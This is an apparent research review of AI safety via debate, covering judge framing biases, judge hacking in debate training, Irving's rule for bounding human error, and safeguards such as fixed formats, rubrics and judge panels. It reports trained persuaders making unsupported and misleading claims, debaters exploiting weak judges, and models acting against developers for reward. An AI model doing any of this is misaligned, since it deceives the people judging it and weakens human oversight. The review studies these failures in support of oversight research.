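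How quickly a trait spreads also depends on how common it already is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its share of attempts multiplied by its average advantage in reward. If two wordings have the same advantage, one that appears in 1% of speeches is strengthened a fiftieth as much as one that appears in 50%. The developers predicted changes in their model's behaviour more accurately from prevalence and advantage together than from prevalence alone.

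A model may eventually come closer to pursuing the reward on purpose. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can make models more willing to act against their developers' intentions when they believe doing so will earn a higher reward.

### Training against model judges

Researchers have mostly used language models as judges in training experiments. The results show how optimisation affects a judge with consistent weaknesses, but not how easily debaters would learn to exploit a person.

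Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward was almost entirely the change in belief of a model juror that heard no defence. With a juror who began 10% convinced, one prosecutor raised that to about 47% before training and 96% after. After training, it also made several times as many claims that the evidence didn't support. Logical argument, misrepresentation and pressure all tended to go with larger shifts in belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between them.

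Anchoring occurs when an early figure or idea pulls later judgments towards it. The researchers classed it as an acceptable strategy, and it too was associated with larger shifts. A penalty for dishonest persuasion could therefore leave many effects of presentation in place.

Training with an opponent improved accuracy in experiments by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge's verdict on a solution was the only reward, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. When they also trained the model as a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high through much more training. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap left by training on the judge's verdict alone.

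The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which may have delayed some judge hacking. The steadier accuracy is more useful, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

In the experiment, even critics told to raise only material flaws learned to oppose nearly every solution, sometimes over trivial ambiguities, because their reward depended on the solution losing. Training may teach critics to ignore such an instruction if the judge can't reliably tell which flaws matter.

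In preliminary runs with no limit on the critique's length, the critic soon won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. They also attribute the critic's advantage to its ability to adapt its attack to a finished solution.

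Models learned to exploit the judge faster when Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought its accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge, although the additional speeches were not always honest.

They also tried training on a fifth of the problems. The model's mathematical skill transferred less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge transferred with little loss, possibly because the judge makes the same mistakes on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Skill at presentation probably transfers well for the same reason, since a debater can say "50% more" whenever a rate rises from 8 to 12, whether the subject is illness or aircraft.

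In mathematics, a more accurate model has less room for hacking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) puts the maximum gap between a judge's approval and the truth at 1 minus the model's accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time can gain at most 25 points by getting wrong answers approved. Nobody can calculate that limit for a ruling on importance, and a rising win rate looks the same whether debaters are finding better reasons or better wording.

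### Skill before any such training

People might be harder to exploit than a small language model, but current AI systems are already very good at persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and researched them in advance. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and the AI systems moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them helped the debaters narrow the gap but not close it.

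When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI also raised the average donation to Save the Children by more than professional canvassers did (21 pence compared with 7 pence).

The AI systems seem to have won by making many claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed them to human speed and shortened their messages, they made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

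These conversations had no opponent, who could have corrected false claims. But an opponent may not help much when the problem is the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims leaves people unable to work out what matters most, which is what a judge of importance has to do. Most of the attitude change had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again months later, but that wouldn't protect a ruling, since a judge rules straight away.

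### Mistakes that debaters can find

Debaters may learn to exploit even a judge who is nearly always right. In *AI safety via debate* and later work, a debate breaks a large question into smaller ones until a person can answer one directly. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. If they were asked ten at random, they would get all ten right about 90% of the time. But debaters choose which questions to bring, and training rewards a debater who is defending a false claim for finding questions that people get wrong, so all ten could come from the 1% that people answer incorrectly.

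*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to deal with this. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may pick a class of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that class, he can replace the human answer with any other.

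The rule forces Alice to find an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of human answers. Bob could pick the very answers that people get wrong, so if Alice can win whatever he picks, her win can't depend on those mistakes. Irving shows that, between debaters with unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists. He is less sure about debaters with limited computing power.

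Bob can't write out his decision for every question in advance, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob and asking it afresh whether to reject each question. The organisers can check on a random sample that the copy rejects no more than a fraction ε of questions. Bob must still work out a great deal before the debate begins.

A harder problem is that "a fraction of questions" could mean a fraction of the questions people ordinarily receive or of the questions trained debaters bring them. Developers can record the questions debaters ask, but people may be wrong about far more than ε of them. An error rate of ε is more believable for ordinary questions, though nobody knows exactly which questions count as ordinary. Irving acknowledges that the limit on human error is an assumption in both cases.

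In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving offered two approaches. For some questions, developers could estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with better ones from a team of experts given more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little, though Irving said this option "isn't amazing".

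Checking people's rulings on importance against better answers doesn't work well, because the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about significance, and it isn't clear whose answers are better. Setting ε to a value that keeps the system useful doesn't work well either, because it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

Comparing wordings can give a lower limit on how often judges err. If judges would rule in opposite ways on two equivalent, accurate descriptions in 20 of every 100 cases, at least one ruling in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so judges err on at least 10% of the descriptions. But Irving's rule needs an upper limit, and this test doesn't detect cases where a judge is wrong under both wordings.

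Dai also doubted that many true statements would have an argument strong enough to survive. If Bob chooses his class after seeing the main question, he can reject every human answer relevant to it, because those answers cover a tiny share of all possible questions. In the hospital's case, questions about one screening model are a negligible part of what people ordinarily answer, so Bob could overturn every answer to them, and Alice would lose even if she were right. Measuring ε only on questions about flaws in medical devices would limit Bob more, but then someone would have to know how often people err on those questions. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε.

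Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human mistakes have more structure than a single fraction can express. Tiredness produces fairly random errors, while manipulation pushes people in a predictable direction. Presentation effects are predictable in the same way. The same question can fall inside or outside the bad fraction depending on how a debater words it, so the model would have to treat each wording as a separate question.

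### An opponent with the same training

Advocates of debate can reply that training improves both sides. If a debater wins too often by saying "50% more", the opponent will learn to answer that this means four more per 10,000, and the advantage will disappear.

Suppose, in the simplest case, that a presentation technique lets a debater win 58.6% of debates against an opponent who speaks plainly. Once both debaters use it, each wins half the time, so its effect no longer shows in the results. But a debater that returns to plain speech wins only 41.4%, so training keeps both of them using the technique. That may be harmless if the two presentations cancel out in the judge's mind.

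The evidence conflicts on whether the opponent needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics they didn't train were no better than having no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result when it sampled many answers and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge. On some tasks, selecting answers by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. An ordinary critic corrected this, and selecting the critic's most effective arguments added almost nothing. But this method optimises each question separately, so it can't detect a habit that works on every question, which is how presentation is most likely to help a debater.

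An opponent also has to know something useful, and the judge has to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training and found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its claims without testing them. A judge can test a claim that a program fails on a certain input, but has no comparable test for a claim that a flaw is minor.

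The debaters' framings seem most likely to balance out when each description has an equally good counterpart and both debaters are skilled enough to find it. Number formats often have such counterparts, but other material is more likely to favor one side. For example, one debater may have a rare disaster that anybody can picture, while the other has a small benefit spread over millions of people.

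More training can then make the ruling worse by increasing its bias, even as both debaters improve. Suppose presentation at first adds two percentage points to the win rate of the debater who wants to block a release and one point to that of the debater who wants to allow it. Training teaches both to make the most of their material, and these effects rise to nine and three points. If the effects simply subtract, judges who would otherwise split evenly now block the release 56% of the time instead of 51%.

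Developers can cancel the advantage of speaking first or last by swapping the order, but swapping the debaters doesn't help here, because the better material goes with the answer, whoever defends it. If disasters are usually easier to picture than the benefits on the other side, the error will also be in the same direction across cases, so averaging many verdicts won't remove it.

The error could then spread from the speeches to the recommendations. In the design that Kenton and colleagues use, developers keep only the model's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. In mathematics, this removes the critic's bad habits from the finished system. But a model that recommends whether to release a product also chooses which side it will have to defend. If "block it" wins 56% of debates in which both recommendations are equally justified, training will favour "block it".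 The finished model could state its recommendation in neutral language and still have learned it from judges who responded to the more alarming case.

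## Which safeguards make the ruling less sensitive to presentation?

If judges don't respond to a wording, debaters can't learn to exploit it. Irving's rule, which lets one debater overturn a limited share of the judge's answers, is meant to keep human mistakes from deciding the debate. Some of those mistakes may be easier to prevent by controlling what the judge reads, how the judge decides, or how many people judge.

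### Fixed formats

A hospital could require both debaters to give every risk as a count out of 10,000, alongside the present system's rate. That would rule out both relative increases such as "50% more missed cases" and annual totals such as "2,400 a year".

Using a single denominator helps people understand numbers. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes a survey of 1,047 Americans and Germans about an invented heart drug. Some people read that 80 of 800 untreated patients had died, compared with 5 of 100 treated ones. The drug halves the risk, but 71% of the less numerate people and 25% of the more numerate overestimated its effect, apparently because they compared 80 deaths with 5. When the two groups of patients were the same size, 56% of the less numerate and 6% of the more numerate gave a wrong estimate of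 any kind. A common denominator therefore prevented most of the errors among the more numerate, but a much smaller share among the less numerate.

Icon arrays also helped. They show one symbol per person and colour in those who suffer the harm. When the groups differed in size, adding icon arrays reduced wrong estimates from 74% to 42% among the less numerate and from 26% to 15% among the more numerate. Bar graphs may work equally well. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a systematic review that found neither format clearly better.

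These results are about understanding, but a judge can understand a number and still give it too much weight. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,539 people. It described a fictional trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued. Her story added nothing to the statistics, because she had no side effects and the 12.7% of failures already included her. It still made people think the treatment was less effective and made them less willing to try it or give it to their children.

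Half the participants saw an icon array, in which one figure was marked as Jamie's for those who had read about her. The array raised ratings of the treatment's effectiveness by about two-thirds as much as the story lowered them. But it raised them equally for people who had and hadn't read the story, so the story lowered ratings as much with the array as without it. Line and colleagues say that the array helped people use the statistics. But everybody had the same statistics, and the array made the treatment look better, so it could equally be another presentation effect, in the opposite direction from the story's.

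In an earlier experiment with 431 people, Line and colleagues added a second story, about a patient whom the injections had helped. It did not reliably cancel the effect of the first, so a debater can't count on answering one moving case with another. Pairing one success with one failure also misrepresents the trial, which had about seven successes for each failure. A hospital could ban stories, much as courts exclude some prejudicial evidence, but the judge would then lose whatever a story can teach about what a missed illness involves.

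Any standard format will favour one side. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* reports two experiments in which pictures of a very small risk kept people from becoming more averse to a vaccine. That was a good result if people would otherwise have overreacted. But twelve coloured figures among 10,000 are easy to overlook, so the same picture would help the debater who wants to release the hospital's screening model. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes the opposite problem, that showing only the people harmed inflates the perceived risk.

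One safeguard is to show the judge two pictures. The first would show all 10,000 patients, marking the 12 cases missed by the new model and the 8 missed by the present system. The second would show only the 60 patients who have the illness, with the same 12 and 8 marked. Seeing both would help the judge see that a harm can be rare among all patients but common among the sick.

Fixing the format is worthwhile because it prevents debaters from trying dozens of versions and keeping the one that works best. But if the chosen format makes rare harms look too small, it will do so in every debate.

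### Putting flaws side by side

Most people can tell that 24 hours is a reasonable wait for a screening model's result, but not whether 12 misses per 10,000 is a lot. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people give more weight to features they can easily evaluate, and that a comparison can change which features are easy to evaluate.

*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller et al., 2014) describes Hsee's best-known example. One music dictionary had 10,000 entries and was in good condition, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one in good condition, since they didn't know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

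Caviola and colleagues found the same reversal with two imaginary charities. One spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration but saved five lives with the rest. The other spent less on administration and saved fewer than half as many lives. The 94 participants said how much they would give.

| What people saw | To the charity that saved more lives | To the charity with lower administration costs |
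|---|---|---|
| One charity | $156 | $254 |
| Both charities | $310 | $102 |

The money was hypothetical, and the people who saw both charities had to divide a single budget between them, but the reversal was large. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) repeated another of Hsee's studies as part of a survey of 896 Americans and found a weaker effect. One job candidate had written 70 programs and had mediocre grades, while the other had written 10 and had excellent grades. The salaries people offered differed by about half a standard deviation when each person considered only one candidate, but not when they considered both. In the original study, considering both had reversed the difference.

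Comparison probably works partly by slowing people down. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews research showing that people who see options together take longer, compare features more, and rely less on feeling.

A debate about the screening model gives the judge a comparison if the record includes both miss rates, but a critic's report usually doesn't. The hospital could supply one by keeping a short list of past flaws whose seriousness it has settled and asking the judge to rank each new flaw among them.

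Whoever picks the comparisons can then strongly affect the ruling. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people rated how badly charitable projects needed money. When rated separately, the project furthest from its goal scored 5.84 and the one closest to its goal scored 5.59. When rated side by side, they scored 5.92 and 4.70. The comparison barely changed the rating of the needier project but made the other look much less needy. Similarly, a judge who sees four extra missed illnesses beside a flaw that could kill hundreds of people may dismiss the misses as minor. So the hospital should choose its list of comparisons before the debate and not let the debaters add to it.

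### Checklists and criteria

The hospital could tell the judge what to consider instead of helping the judge compare. Liu and colleagues mention that researchers have proposed checklists, explicit criteria and training to reduce errors by judges in court, but their experiment tested none of these. Most of the security experts who used the CVSS rubric contradicted some of their earlier ratings, but that study didn't vary the wording, so a rubric might still protect against framing.

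A rubric should protect best when it makes the judge settle the trade-off before hearing the debate. The screening model returns results six hours sooner, so for every 10,000 patients it saves 60,000 hours of waiting, but it also misses four more illnesses. That is 15,000 hours saved for each extra missed illness. If the judge decides in advance that one missed illness is as bad as 20,000 hours of waiting, the judge should block release, whether the debaters talk about misses, successes or annual totals.

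But the exchange rate the judge gives may depend on how the question is worded. "How many hours of waiting would justify one missed illness?" encourages large, abstract answers. The hospital could instead ask how many people would each have to get their results six hours sooner to justify one missed illness. A rate of 15,000 hours per miss is equivalent to 2,500 such people, but a judge might accept one description of the trade and refuse the other. The choice of answers on the form could matter too, as it did for the clinicians who estimated the risk of violence.

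A strict rule also defeats part of the purpose of debate. If a debater points out that all four extra misses are likely to be children, the judge should be able to reconsider. One compromise is to let judges depart from the rate they set, but require them to name the fact that changed their minds, not just say that the opponent made it sound serious. This wouldn't stop a judge from citing a fact that had only become more vivid, but it would leave a record that others could check.

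### Warnings and training

There is little good evidence that warnings help. Teaching people about the identified-victim effect only made them less generous to Rokia, and knowing about a technique didn't protect the judges in Liu and colleagues' debates from it. Training hasn't removed order effects or the influence of an answer form either.

A warning to be careful doesn't specify how much the judge should correct, or even in which direction. *Health numeracy in Japan* described the risk of an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. The less numerate people thought the operation riskier when they read the survival rate, the opposite of what most people would expect. So a judge warned that death rates sound frightening would have corrected in the wrong direction.

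In that study, the wording made no detectable difference to the more numerate group, so hospitals might do better to select numerate judges than to warn ordinary ones. But numeracy doesn't protect people from every framing effect, and a judge who can convert a number may not think to do it. Training judges to take a specific step, such as stating every rate as both misses and successes before ruling, seems more promising than training them to recognise bias, though nobody has tested this in a debate.

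### Panels of judges

If wording can sway one judge, the hospital might ask five and take a majority vote. When judges make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability *p*, a majority of five is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If five judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if one debater's framing lowers every judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time, less often than a single judge would be.

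| Number of judges | Majority right, at 60% each | Majority right, at 45% each | Points lost to the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 5 | 68% | 41% | 28 |
| 25 | 85% | 31% | 54 |

A larger panel is more accurate than a smaller one without the framing, but the framing reduces its accuracy more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes several theorems whose optimistic conclusions hold only in suitable circumstances. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes juries as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors in AI debate, but warns that when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

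The same arithmetic applies to rulings on importance, which may have no right answer. Suppose that 58.6% of judges would block release after reading one wording and 41.4% after reading another. With panels of five, the figures become 66% and 34%, so the share of rulings that depend on the wording rises from about 17% to about 32%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's majority votes on scientific questions were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

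Most of that improvement came from the debates. The researchers calculated the majority votes from individual verdicts. After the debates, about 61% of the individual verdicts were right, so voting added only a percentage point or two. Before the debates, a little under half of the individual verdicts were right, and the majority was right slightly less often, as the formula predicts.

Some of these people then discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion might help in other settings, but it also lets judges share whichever example struck them most, which would make their errors less independent.

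Panels of AI judges share errors to a striking degree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated in panels made up of copies of one model, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Using a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), *K* judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduce random error only as much as

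*K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.7, five judges are worth about 1.3.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily solve this. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched a specialised scoring model's answer in 82 of 83 cases where that model had been confidently wrong. In the experiments on debate, discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models gained nothing. But the varied panels mixed assigned personalities as well as models, and the researchers call their panel results preliminary.

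A panel could be more useful if its members read different wordings of the same facts. Three of six judges might read about misses and the other three about successes, with every figure calculated from the same record. The wording would then push the two halves in opposite directions, much as swapping the order of speeches balances the effect of position. A large disagreement between the halves would also be a sign to the hospital that the wording mattered. Someone would have to check the rewritten speeches, because AI models sometimes change a claim's content when they reword it.

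### Model judges

A current language model used as the judge instead of a person can still be influenced by framing, although it has no personal stake in the case and can read two versions of it without remembering the first. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 60 news events, half of them real. They asked four models from different developers to rate each event's severity from 1 to 5. Compared with plain headlines, emotional headlines with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

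When the models also received the article, the bias in severity fell by 54% to 80%, but some remained in all four. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines, about 0.16 to 0.35 points of bias remained. The article's role is similar to that of the full record in a debate, so the result supports giving judges the record but also suggests that the record won't be enough to remove the bias.

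In a separate task, the models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the plain ones. They could evidently detect the slant and still be influenced by it. The same may be true of some of Liu and colleagues' human judges.

Zhou and Zhang often changed several things at once. For instance, the emotional headlines also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, so the models may have been responding partly to the lost information. The comparisons also lack confidence intervals that allow for differences between events. But the effect had the same direction in every model, which suggests that a panel of different models would not cancel it.

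Stronger models seem less sensitive to some kinds of presentation. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the strongest models'. Prompts are a less reliable safeguard. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to protect models with instructions, step-by-step reasoning and direct changes to their internal activity, and describes the protection as partial or limited to particular settings.

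A hospital might therefore use models to flag debates where wording may affect the ruling, rather than to make the rulings. It could give a model every debate in several equivalent wordings and, when the model's answer changed, send the case to a larger group of people. The model would miss wordings that sway only humans, but running it would cost little.

### Testing the ruling directly

Nobody has run the test of these safeguards that matters most for rulings on importance. In it, researchers would give every judge the same agreed record about the screening model, with both miss rates, the number of patients and the waiting times. They would then randomly assign each judge to one of two debates, with speeches that word those facts to favour blocking release in one and allowing it in the other. The judges would rule and rate the importance of the extra misses from 0 to 100.

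If 58.6% of the first group and 41.4% of the second blocked release, the gap would match the shift that Liu and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. That comes to about 130 per group, or 260 in all, which is smaller than Liu and colleagues' own experiment.

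The number of people needed rises quickly for smaller effects, and Liu and colleagues' figure may overstate the effect of wording alone. If rewording alone produced half the gap, 54.3% against 45.7%, a trial would need about 530 people per group to detect it. Showing that a safeguard such as icon arrays cut the original gap in half would take four groups of about 1,040, with each wording tested with and without the arrays. That is more than 4,000 people, which may explain why there is so little direct evidence for safeguards. Having each judge rule on several cases would reduce the number of people, provided that nobody saw the same case twice. Using the ratings from 0 to 100 would probably also help, because a rating can show a change too small to reverse a ruling.

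A gap of 17 points would mean that at least 17 judges in every 100 would have ruled differently with the other wording. The real number could be higher, because a story about a missed patient might make some judges more severe and irritate others into leniency, and the two reactions would partly cancel in the totals. For the same reason, finding no gap wouldn't prove that individual judges were unaffected. Researchers could check by asking some judges to rule again weeks later, some after reading the other version and the rest after rereading the same one, and comparing how many in each group changed their rulings.

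The test would answer a call from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for experiments on how small changes in input affect human oversight. AISI says that these methods depend on stability, so a small change in the input shouldn't drastically change the output, and that it knows of no earlier work on the question. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, some of them at AISI, also puts "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

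A small change is hard to define for most inputs. Rewording an agreed record avoids this problem when the judge can calculate each version's figures from the other's, because the facts are the same in both.
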